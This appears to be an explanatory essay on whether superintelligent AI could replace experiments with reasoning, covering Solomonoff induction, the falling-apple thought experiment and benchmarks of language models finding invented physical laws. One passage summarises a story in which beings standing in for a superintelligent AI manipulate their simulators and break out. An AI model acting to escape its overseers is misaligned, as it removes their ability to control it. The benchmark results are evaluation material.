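# Can superintelligent reasoning replace experiment in untested physical regimes?

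## What is disputed and what an experiment provides

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that reasons far better than the best humans in every field. Writers on the subject disagree about how much one could achieve in physics, biology or engineering by reasoning from existing observations, before anyone runs a new test. The answer matters for how fast a superintelligence could produce new medicines, machines or weapons, since faster computers speed up thought but not the growth of a bacterial culture. It also matters for the broader question of whether anyone can predict the results of a first-of-a-kind action, meaning one with no close precedent.

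Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that better thinking often makes a test unnecessary, because earlier observations already contain the answer and people have failed to see it. They make this case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book against building superintelligence. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal had argued in April 2023 that no amount of intelligence removes the need for observations suited to the deduction. In titotal's view, someone has to isolate the unknowns, the effect has to be large enough for the instrument to detect, and often someone has to build the instrument for that one job.

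### The strong and the moderate claim

The strong claim is that a superintelligence could work out the science it needs without any new experiments. The moderate claim is that it would need some, but far fewer than human scientists do, and would finish them faster.

Hardly anyone defends the strong claim without qualification. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story, comes closest in print. In it, a superintelligence considers general relativity after seeing three webcam frames of a falling apple. Yudkowsky argues that an ideal reasoner learns something from any observation even slightly correlated with the question, and that human scientists use far less of this information than they could. A narrower version of the strong claim is harder to dismiss. Physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, and those laws can be written in a few lines. On this version,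 everything else about ordinary matter should follow from them by calculation, and an experiment would only save computing time.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were defending the moderate claim. They compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back and one hour in the store, which represents experiments. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the riding to twelve minutes but makes the whole trip only two and a half times faster. They then argue that this comparison is too gloomy because a fast thinker can also shorten the time spent on experiments. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* (If Anyone Builds It), they judge that the remaining delay would probably not hinder a superintelligence much.

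Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also belongs with the moderates. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would solve everything within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He thinks more talent could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, but that each experiment on cells or animals would still take a minimum amount of time. Even titotal is closer to this camp than the tone of the reply suggests, holding that an AI could deduce the laws of physics far faster than humanity did from the same information, but not without the experiments that supplied it.

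The writer Kevin Kelly takes the most sceptical position, and calls the belief that greater intelligence can solve problems by itself "thinkism". In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, published on The Technium, he says that no AI could contemplate all past fission experiments and come up with working fusion in a day, or learn how the human body works by reading the literature. His argument counts against the strong claim but has much less force against the moderate one, because he gives no reason to think that any reasoner would need as many experiments as humans happened to need.

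Most of the current dispute is about how much intelligence helps, which Luuk (2026) tried to calculate in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In Luuk's model, an agent tests hypotheses one at a time from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. It picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of a productive test is β + (1 − β)r. The advantage of a more intelligent agent is the ratio of its chance to that of a less intelligent one. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, a perfect agent (β = 1) succeeds in every test and an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) in 10.9% of them, which makes the perfect agent about nine times faster. The ratio never exceeds ten (1 / 0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become.

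Luuk then ran simulations in which a perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each took a hundred. Both totals are about the length of nine tests, so the difference between them comes from waiting for the tests to finish.

In the model, reasoning cannot shorten the time an unavoidable test takes, but the number of unavoidable tests is an assumption. The model assumes that every undecided hypothesis requires one full test, that intelligence cannot make the test faster, and that reanalysing old data never settles the hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares reject these assumptions and list ways to skip, combine or speed up tests. The ceiling of ten also depends on the value of β chosen for the ordinary agent; with β = 0.01 it would be a hundred.

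### Three gaps an experiment can fill

"We need an experiment" can mean three quite different things, and greater intelligence helps with them unequally.

The law gap is ignorance of which physical laws hold under the conditions in question. Someone who has handled only wood, glass and stone knows a lot about how solid objects push one another, but nothing in that experience suggests that two fridge magnets will attract each other across empty space, or repel when one is turned round. Holding two magnets near each other is enough to show both effects. Particle physicists have the same problem. Amodei points out that they have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. But closing a law gap does not always require new data. Sometimes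 old observations already favour one law and nobody has noticed, and a better mind has an advantage in those cases.

The computation gap is the inability to work out, with the computing power at hand, what known laws imply. A baker who wants to halve the sugar in a cake might know the exact weight and composition of every ingredient, and no unknown force acts on the batter. The baker still has to bake the cake to find out how high it will rise. This experiment replaces a calculation, so a faster computer or a better approximation could in principle make it unnecessary. Whether a good enough approximation exists depends on the problem, and no amount of intelligence can produce one that mathematics rules out.

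AI has recently settled open problems in pure mathematics, where results don't depend on measurement. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) lists a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and ten further results formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Because none of these results needed a measurement, they don't show how far reasoning alone would get with a real liquid, a cell or a bomb.

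The fact gap is ignorance of particular facts about the system being studied, such as the impurities in a piece of silicon. The physicist titotal observes that a photograph of grass does not give the density or mass of the blades, so anyone explaining why they bend has to guess both. In another of titotal's examples, an AI chats with an employee of an AI company for a week and then gets one guess at the employee's password. From the chats, the AI can infer the employee's native language, rough age and education, and it can rank likely passwords above random strings. It then finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. The employee's parents had adopted the cat from somebody else, who had named it about twenty years before. The problem involves no unknown law of nature and no long calculation, but the chats contain almost no information about the name. Trying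 the most common cat names would beat chance, but the AI would probably still be wrong.

*That Alien Message* concedes that an observation carries no information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation. Optimists can fairly say that many missing facts are quick to find. Anyone who can ask the employee's mother has the answer within a minute. One-shot success means getting a new artifact to work on its first real use, without earlier full trials. It is a much harder standard than fast progress because a missing fact can defeat a single blind attempt even when finding that fact would take almost no time.

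DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, considers a related objection that if reasoning becomes abundant, choosing and interpreting experiments should become easy too, since both consist largely of reasoning. DeBardeleben accepts this and places the limit at whatever inference cannot supply: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model."

In practice the gaps overlap. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by three days, and extra computing power cannot supply the missing digits. Amodei counts this among the limits that even a very powerful AI would barely shift. An experiment is of limited help too, because a second run will not start from exactly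 the same state as the first.

### Regimes, interpolation and extrapolation

A physical regime is a range of conditions (of energy, pressure, scale or complexity) in which certain effects dominate. In an untested regime, no one has yet made the relevant measurements, so predictions have to be based on something else. The example of a spring shows how such predictions can go wrong.

Suppose someone hangs small weights from a spring and finds that forces of 1, 2 and 3 newtons stretch it by 2, 4 and 6 centimetres. The readings fit a straight-line law, F = 50x, with the force F in newtons and the stretch x in metres. The law gives 2.5 newtons for a stretch of 5 centimetres. This is interpolation, because 5 centimetres lies between measured stretches. The law also gives 25 newtons for a stretch of 50 centimetres. This is extrapolation, the use of a model outside the range of the data it was fitted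 to.

A second law, F = 50x + 200x³, gives 3.04 newtons at 6 centimetres instead of 3. Throughout the measured range, the difference between the two laws is too small to detect with a scale that reads to the nearest tenth of a newton, so either law works for interpolation. At 50 centimetres, however, the second law gives 50 newtons, double the first. A superintelligence with only these readings could write down both laws and might reasonably prefer the simpler one, but it could not determine from the readings which was right.

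Defenders of the strong claim can fairly reply that effects dominating one regime often leave faint traces in the next. Had the scale read to a hundredth of a newton, the extra 0.04 newtons would have shown up at 6 centimetres, and an attentive reader of the notebook could have learned something about large stretches without making one. In a third possibility, however, the wire follows the straight line exactly up to 30 centimetres and then gives way permanently. Readings below 6 centimetres would contain no trace of that at any precision. Only knowledge from elsewhere would help, such as earlier tests on the same steel.

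In *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, the newsletter writer chaotropy argues that a model's predictions beyond the range of measured data are only guesses, and that no reasoning can replace a new measurement there. The spring example suggests that this is right about sudden thresholds when nothing else is known about the material, but too strong about effects that start small. Researchers may not know before the test which kind they will encounter.

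Computer simulations have the same limits. A simulation that agrees with experiment can rule out many bad designs before anyone builds them, but, as DeBardeleben notes, measurements from the world establish where its results can be trusted. Outside that range, the simulation may omit a process that matters in reality. Repeating the simulation will not reveal the omission, because every run leaves out the same process.

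### Nine cases

How much a superintelligence could do without testing depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research group, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It defends working out that difficulty on paper, and its examples include Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. It also admits that it picked its examples to make the point, and that the failed attempts might make the approach look less promising.

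The nine cases that follow therefore include surprises as well as successes. In each, we can separate what reasoning supplied from what a test supplied or would have to supply. The cases are not a random sample, so the share of successes among them does not show how often reasoning succeeds in general.

Three of the cases mainly concern the law gap. The falling apple is the extreme case because there is almost no data. In the invented worlds, AI systems search for laws that researchers made up, and general relativity is the historical example of a theory that went beyond the evidence available for it. The computation gap is the main problem in materials, where physicists know the equations but cannot solve them exactly, and in laser fusion, where simulations predicted ignition before any experiment achieved it. It is also the main obstacle for molecular nanotechnology, where there is also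 no finished device to check the calculations against. Proteins and drugs first face a computation gap, which past experiments helped to narrow, and then a fact gap about the human body. Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, involves a fact gap because it exceeded its predicted yield after the model left something out. Spacecraft also involve a fact gap, since engineers have to build for conditions they can only partly reproduce on the ground.

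## The falling apple: how much physics three video frames could reveal

Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple takes up two sentences of *That Alien Message*. Most of the story is about a civilisation that decodes a message from the stars.

### The story and the claim

The people in the story live on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second. Analysts record each change as a bit, and after about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of 512 columns by 256 rows. Another picture follows every ten years. The first could show either objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. The second rules out the automaton. The third shows how the objects accelerate, and physicists have to revise their equations heavily.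 The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

The pictures turn out to come from rather dim beings outside the universe, who are running it as a simulation. The humans learn to manipulate these beings and break out. In the story, the humans represent a superintelligent AI and the outsiders us.

Yudkowsky claims that by the third frame of the falling apple, the superintelligence might rank general relativity below Newton's theory, but it would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". The third frame matters because two positions give only a speed, and it takes three to show that the speed is changing. Yudkowsky adds that the first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. In Newton's theory, two masses m₁ and m₂ attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In general relativity, which Einstein published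 in 1915, mass curves space and time, and falling objects follow the curvature.

The plot fits the moderate claim better than the strong one. Millennia after the first picture, the humans still don't fully know the outsiders' physics. They learn more by reading the outsiders' physics papers, which report experiments, and they get their first machines by paying someone outside to mix some vials. They also start with centuries of their own science. A reader objected in a 2008 comment on the story that Einstein's mind had developed through a lifetime of rich experience, which an AI that had seen only three frames would lack.

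### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky measures how much anyone could learn from data against Solomonoff induction, a mathematical recipe for prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Write the observations as a string of zeros and ones.
2. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the string.
3. Give each program a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
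4. Discard each program whose output disagrees with the observations so far.
5. To predict the next bit, compare the total weight of the surviving programs that print a 1 next with the total weight of those that print a 0.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of zeros. A short program prints zeros forever, and a longer one prints ten zeros and then only ones. Suppose the first takes 20 bits and the second 35. Both fit a string of ten zeros, but the first has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would give another zero a probability of 99.997%.

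If a 500-bit program produces the string, the predictor can give the correct next bit a probability of half or less at most 500 times, however long the string becomes. Each such failure removes at least half of the remaining programs' total weight. That total starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, because the 500-bit program always remains. Sterkenburg (2026) proves the general result in *Solomonoff Induction*.

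Yudkowsky concedes that there is also a limit on how fast anyone can learn. On average, one new bit can remove at most half of the remaining probability. If the predictor gives a 1 the probability p, seeing a 1 removes 1 − p of that remaining probability and seeing a 0 removes p. The expected loss is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at one half when p is one half. When the predictor gives one value 99% probability, seeing the bit removes only about 2% on average. For the same reason, as he also concedes, a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version.

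### Counting the bits

Yudkowsky guesses in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) that the laws of physics take 500 bits. That looks low, because current theories contain about 26 constants known only from measurement. Writing each to six digits would take about 20 bits, or 520 bits for the constants alone.

Even so, a video frame is much larger by comparison. A webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, holds 7,372,800 bits. If only one bit in 10,000 were fully informative about the laws, a single frame would supply about 737 useful bits, more than enough to pick one law out of all possible 500-bit laws. A commenter on titotal's post argued similarly that general relativity probably takes less than a kilobyte of code, while the images hold a couple of megabytes.

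But the bits are highly correlated. Neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same colour, and the second frame is almost a copy of the first. titotal observes that a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on captures no more useful information than a Game Boy camera.

An AI could learn a lot from the first few frames, as titotal accepts. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near the centre of its image move further than marks near the edge, and some marks disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. From this, an AI could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. But the gains shrink quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

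The three frames contain very little information about the apple's motion. Locating the apple among a frame's 307,200 pixels takes only about 18 bits. Three frames give three positions, just enough to calculate the apple's starting position, starting velocity and acceleration if the acceleration is constant. Checking whether it is constant would take a fourth frame.

Those 18 bits could not distinguish Newton's theory from Einstein's either. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's prediction for a dropped apple by roughly one part in a billion. Both theories put the apple in the same pixel, so the video doesn't change their relative odds. If Newton's theory were 20 bits shorter than Einstein's, it would be about a million times more probable both before and after the video.

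People disagree about whether Einstein's theory or Newton's is shorter. One commenter told titotal that Einstein's equation needs very few symbols once someone has mastered the geometry of curved spaces, and that Newton's theory looks simpler partly because we take flat space for granted. In titotal's view, Einstein's equation becomes ugly when written out in full, and a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, only a constant downward force. The commenter replied that ease of computing is a different matter, since Solomonoff induction counts a program's length and ignores its running time. That is correct, but the constant force is also very short to write down, so it is a serious competitor on length alone.

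The other large unknown is everything a program needs besides the laws. To print the pixels, it must specify a planet, an apple on it, and a camera pointing at the apple from a certain place. The commenters called the part that leads from laws to pixels "bridge rules", and one thought it would be far longer than the laws. Yudkowsky supports that view in *Complexity and Intelligence*, where he explains that a program for the entire universe needs only the laws, whereas a program that prints just the Earth must also specify where to look, which takes vastly more bits. Lang (2025) likewise says in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* that a realistic hypothesis must describe both the universe and the observer's place in it.

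A commenter on the optimistic side guessed that the bridge rules might fit into about a megabyte, or 8 million bits. Three raw frames hold about 22 million bits. If ordinary compression reduced them to 7 million, a program that stores the compressed frames and prints them would be about a million bits shorter than the program containing the physics, and Solomonoff induction would favour it by a factor of 2 to the power of a million. More footage would eventually reverse the result, because the stored copy grows with every frame while the laws stay the same length. The same commenter thought a gigabyte of video might be enough, which is over 300 times as much as three raw frames. Nobody has calculated the length of the bridge rules, and if they are much shorter than a megabyte, less footage could be enough.

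### Rival explanations

Titotal takes the passage to mean that an AI would assign a high probability to Newtonian gravity after three frames, and a fairly high probability to general relativity after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker, so some of titotal's objections address a claim he did not quite make. They are still good objections to the idea that the AI would know the law of gravity.

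Many explanations fit an apple that speeds up as it falls. The camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. The ground might pull equally on everything, or pull on some hidden property like electric charge. Objects might also accelerate unless something stops them. The spaceship explanation partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that, in a small enough region, nobody can tell gravity from acceleration, so an AI that thought of the spaceship would already have one of the theory's main ideas.

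Newton's explanation also requires an object that isn't in the video. titotal argues that the AI would have to imagine something about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything it can see, with its centre millions of times further away, and that Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) counts heavily against this. That argument is too quick, because Solomonoff induction penalises long descriptions and "10²⁵" is a short one. A commenter added that once an AI has thought of attraction between masses, imagining a planet isn't a big step. The main difficulty is that the video can't confirm the planet, since a body four times as massive and twice as far away would pull on the apple just as hard.

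The video also would not show how gravity changes with distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law, and a webcam can detect neither change. One commenter replied that an inverse-square law is the natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence spreading out from a point covers an area that grows as r². titotal agreed that this guess was worth considering, but asked what evidence three frames gave that the force varied with distance at all.

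The Moon provides a much better test of whether gravity follows an inverse-square law than more falling apples would. It is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so under that law its acceleration towards the Earth should be 1/3,600 of the apple's, or about 0.0027 metres per second squared. The size and period of its orbit give that value. Historians disagree about whether an apple really led Newton to universal gravity in 1666, as he claimed. *How a falling apple could have helped Newton discover universal gravity* (2024) proposes that a thought experiment about a projectile could have led to the same idea using only what Galileo knew in 1611. That would be an impressive result for a thought experiment, but it would rely on Galileo's knowledge of a round Earth, its Moon, and four moons circling Jupiter.

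titotal's best-known example has two apples in it. Each has a mass of 0.1 kilograms, and they are half a metre apart. titotal puts the gravitational force between them at about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons and the resulting acceleration at 2 × 10⁻¹² metres per second squared. The second figure is wrong by a factor of more than ten, because dividing a force by 0.1 kilograms makes the number ten times larger. Here are the corrected values for apples that start at rest in empty space, with no other forces on them:

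| | titotal's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The collision time treats the apples as points. Real apples 8 centimetres across would touch about an hour earlier.

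Even with these corrections, a webcam couldn't detect the gravitational attraction between two apples. At 30 frames per second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, in which each apple would move about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres towards the other. If a pixel covers two millimetres of the scene, that movement is less than a 30-billionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, by titotal's estimate. That is over seven billion times the gravitational force. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side could change the airflow in a way that draws them together. To measure such a force in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

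But titotal goes too far in saying that the two apples count against Newton's theory. The theory predicts that their attraction would be too weak to see, so not seeing it is no evidence against the theory. But without visible attraction, an observer has one less reason to come up with the theory.

### Light, shadow and simulated images

Most of the pixels in the video have nothing to do with the apple's path, and some readers thought those pixels held the best information. One commenter on *That Alien Message* listed what an AI might learn from a video of a falling rock: the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the chemistry of the rock and of the light source, the structure of the camera, and the colours humans can see.

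Several items on the list probably can't be inferred from a short webcam clip. Calculating the strength of gravity requires a length scale, which the video doesn't contain. An apple 8 centimetres wide that falls at the normal rate looks the same as an apple 8 metres wide that accelerates a hundred times as fast, if the larger apple is a hundred times as far away. Air resistance would be hard to detect because an apple released at the first frame is moving at only about 0.65 metres per second by the third, when the drag on it is less than a thousandth of its weight.

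Inferring chemistry from the frames is difficult for a different reason. Chemists identify substances from a spectrum, which records how much light arrives at each wavelength. A webcam records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and many different spectra produce the same three numbers. Another commenter on the story made this point, as did titotal in 2023.

Shadows are better evidence. An AI could probably use the shading in one frame to work out the apple's shape, the direction of the light and roughly how wide the source looks. One of titotal's readers suggested a longer route, from the behaviour of light to Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism, and then to relativity. Einstein's thinking did start from Maxwell's equations, but nobody in the discussion showed how to get the equations from the pixels, and everyone proposing such routes already knew where they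 had to end. An AI starting from nothing would have to find the right route among countless others that lead to false theories.

Near the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. Ordinary-looking images can therefore come from a world without either law. Real photographs could still be more informative, since a camera might record subtle optical effects that a graphics program leaves out. One commenter who made this point agreed that an AI would not infer general relativity from titotal's pictures. Another argued that even a fake apple is evidence about its maker's universe, because somebody had to evolve, build a computer and want a picture of an apple.

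An ideal reasoner would have to take both possibilities seriously, and nobody knows how it would divide its confidence between them. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai includes the question of what the method would imply about whether we live in a simulation.

### Listing a hypothesis and having grounds to act on it

No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general method can identify all of them, so no machine can fully separate the programs that fit the data from those that don't.

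A cleverer procedure would not avoid this problem, as Sterkenburg shows with a short proof. Suppose a program could eventually learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate. We could run it, see which bit it predicts is more likely to come next, write down the other one, and repeat. A computer can generate the resulting sequence by following these steps, but the program predicts every bit wrongly, so it cannot exist.

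Researchers can build limited versions that consider only short programs and stop them after a fixed time, but these lose the guarantee and depend more heavily on the choice of programming language. In Neth's example, some languages make "ten zeros and then ones" shorter to write than "zeros for ever". Similarly, general relativity would take only a few bits to write in a language that had it as a built-in command. With the exact method, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, but three frames are not much data, and a program that translates between two languages may well be longer than a 500-bit law. Neth argues that defenders face a dilemma, because no one can run the exact predictors, which eventually agree, and the versions people can run don't always do so.

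This weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it might seem to, because he uses Solomonoff induction only as an upper bound. He says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come close to it. He establishes that the bound is far above human performance, but not how much of that gap a real machine could close.

The claim that the AI would have general relativity among its hypotheses is trivially true under Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable law before the first frame arrives. A real machine can examine only some hypotheses, so including general relativity would be an achievement, though a believable one for an AI that has explored a great deal of mathematics. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it. But as titotal says, a monkey at a typewriter could write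 down Newton's equations without having deduced them. To support a deduction, the frames must give the AI a reason to rely on one law over another.

Suppose an AI has to decide, from the video alone, whether a probe launched straight up at 12 kilometres per second will come back, ignoring air resistance. If gravity is equally strong at every height, the probe will rise about 7,300 kilometres and fall back. Under Newton's law of gravitation and the Earth's true mass, it will never return. Both laws fit all three frames, so an AI considering both couldn't tell which outcome to expect.

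The list would help it choose a test. Another commenter on the story observed in 2008 that to learn how things behave when conditions change, you have to change them, by dropping one rock and comparing it with a rock that nobody dropped. Here the condition to change is height. An object weighed on a sensitive spring scale three kilometres up in a balloon would be about a thousandth lighter than on the ground if Newton is right, and exactly the same weight if the pull is constant. That reading would show which is correct, while thousands more frames of the same apple would not.

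## Invented worlds: how well AI systems find unfamiliar laws

Several research groups now let AI systems run their own experiments in simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. A model that works through a task in many steps, running experiments along the way, is called an agent.

Language models have read Newton's law of gravitation many times, so a correct answer about our own world could come from memory. They can't have memorised the law of a newly invented world. Researchers who build such a world in a simulator know its law exactly, so they can grade the answer and count every experiment the system runs. This makes invented worlds a fair test of how much evidence a system needs to find an unfamiliar law. Training a model only on old texts also limits what it can recall, but gives it no experiments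 to run.

Even in an invented world, the models can draw on the large amount of physics they were trained on, and people build these worlds from ideas that physicists already use. A system could do well in them and still fail to propose a law unlike any that people have written down.

### DiscoverPhysics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026) tested 11 language models on 22 invented worlds, half of them published and half kept private. In each world, particles move on a flat surface under a hidden law. In one, the attraction fades exponentially beyond a certain distance. In another, everything drifts north and is also pulled to the centre. A "dark matter" world has ten invisible particles that pull on everything else. A "three species" world has particles that look identical but differ in strength, and one kind repels instead of attracting.

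An agent gets up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it chooses where to release test particles, how fast they start and when to measure them, and in some worlds it also sets their mass or charge. The simulator returns the measurements with about 5% random noise. The agent can also propose a formula and have a program fit the constants. At the end it submits a written explanation and a computer program that predicts how particles move.

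To pass, an agent has to do well on both. The program's average squared error on new particles must be less than a tenth of the variance in their positions. The explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 from another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which marks it against a rubric written by people. Each model made five attempts at every world, with these results in May 2026:

| Model | Mean explanation score | Worlds passed in one attempt (average) | Worlds passed at least once in five |
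|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.22 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

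Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once, but a single attempt succeeded only about a quarter of the time. The lower figure matters more to anyone who has to act on one answer. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of any model but passed fewer worlds than Claude Opus 4.7.

### From first experiment to final law

In the "oscillator" world, one particle sits at the centre and acts on another that moves. GPT-5.5 solved it in one attempt, giving the moving particle's acceleration towards the centre as

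a = 0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2) / r

where p₁ is the strength of the central particle, p₂ is the inertia of the moving one, r is the distance between them and t is the time. If p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and the distance is 2, the acceleration is 0.4 inwards at the start. It falls to zero at t = 1, becomes 0.4 outwards at t = 2, and is back to 0.4 inwards at t = 4.

Wiemann and colleagues describe two attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at this world, which differed only in the random seed. Both began with a broad sweep of positions and times. In the successful attempt, the agent noticed that the particles' velocities rose and fell, so in round 2 it measured over much longer times. In round 3 it concluded that the force itself changed with time and asked for a fit. The fit supported this conclusion in round 4, and the agent submitted the right law.

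In the failed attempt, the agent decided after round 1 that the force was simply proportional to 1/r. It then measured over very short times, when that is almost true. At t = 0.1 the pull is only about 1% weaker than at the start, a change too small to detect through the noise. In round 3 a fit failed because of an error, in round 4 the agent measured over even shorter times, and in round 5 it confidently submitted the wrong law.

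The failed attempt used one more round than the successful one. It went wrong because every follow-up measurement came from a regime where both laws predict nearly the same result, and the agent unknowingly extrapolated from there.

### Laws the models missed

The two strongest models did worst where something important was hidden. In the three-species world, all ten of their attempts gave every particle the same strength. In the dark-matter world, none of their attempts proposed invisible particles.

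The models already had some of the evidence in their data. In one dark-matter attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In two three-species attempts, it worked out that the particles had different strengths but dismissed the result as overfitting (mistaking noise for a pattern). These cases support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people often run another test when they could have learned more from the last one. But the models also chose poor experiments. In the three-species world, neither released a test particle close to a single source, which would have measured that source's strength directly.

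Wiemann and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 classify 50 failed attempts by the two models on the public worlds, counting only failures of prediction. In 15 of them, the main problem was that the agent never considered the right kind of law. In nine, it didn't design an experiment that could distinguish between competing explanations. Another ten failed mainly because of numerical technique. In four of those, GPT-5.5 found the correct inverse-square law but wrote a program that went wrong when a particle flew straight through the centre. A model isn't an ideal judge of its own mistakes, but failures like those four are weak evidence about the ability to discover laws.

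### Exploring without being told what to look for

Agents in DiscoverPhysics are warned that the laws may be unfamiliar and asked to find them. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gave 12 models only the instruction "Explore freely and report what you learn."

Each model explored a simulated room of balls and boxes for up to 100 turns. On each turn, the model could push, throw, hold, move or release an object, or wait. It could also build equipment, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. One of the 15 scenes followed ordinary physics, and each of the others changed one law. In one, an object four times as heavy as another fell with half the acceleration. In another, red and blue balls jumped upwards every third time they touched.

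Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, judged the reports. A discovery had to state the altered law correctly, including the objects and conditions it applied to, and the recorded experiments had to support the report's claims. The October 2026 scores for the 14 altered scenes were as follows (the average number of turns also includes the ordinary scene):

| Model | Law correct | Claims supported | Both (discovery) | Average turns used |
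|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 85.8 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 91.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 87.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 36.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 10.9 |
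| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 9.5% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 2.4% | 0% | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.6 |

The percentages are consistent with three attempts per scene, or 42 in all, which would mean GPT-6-Astra made seven discoveries. Its other reports were usually sound but incomplete. For example, in a scene where red balls attract each other, it established the attraction but not how the force changed with distance. Claude Opus 5 named the right law nearly as often, but none of its reports passed the evidence check.

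In its best work, GPT-6-Astra chose experiments that could prove an idea wrong. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the opposite colour. GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red, so it concluded that the balls swap colours.

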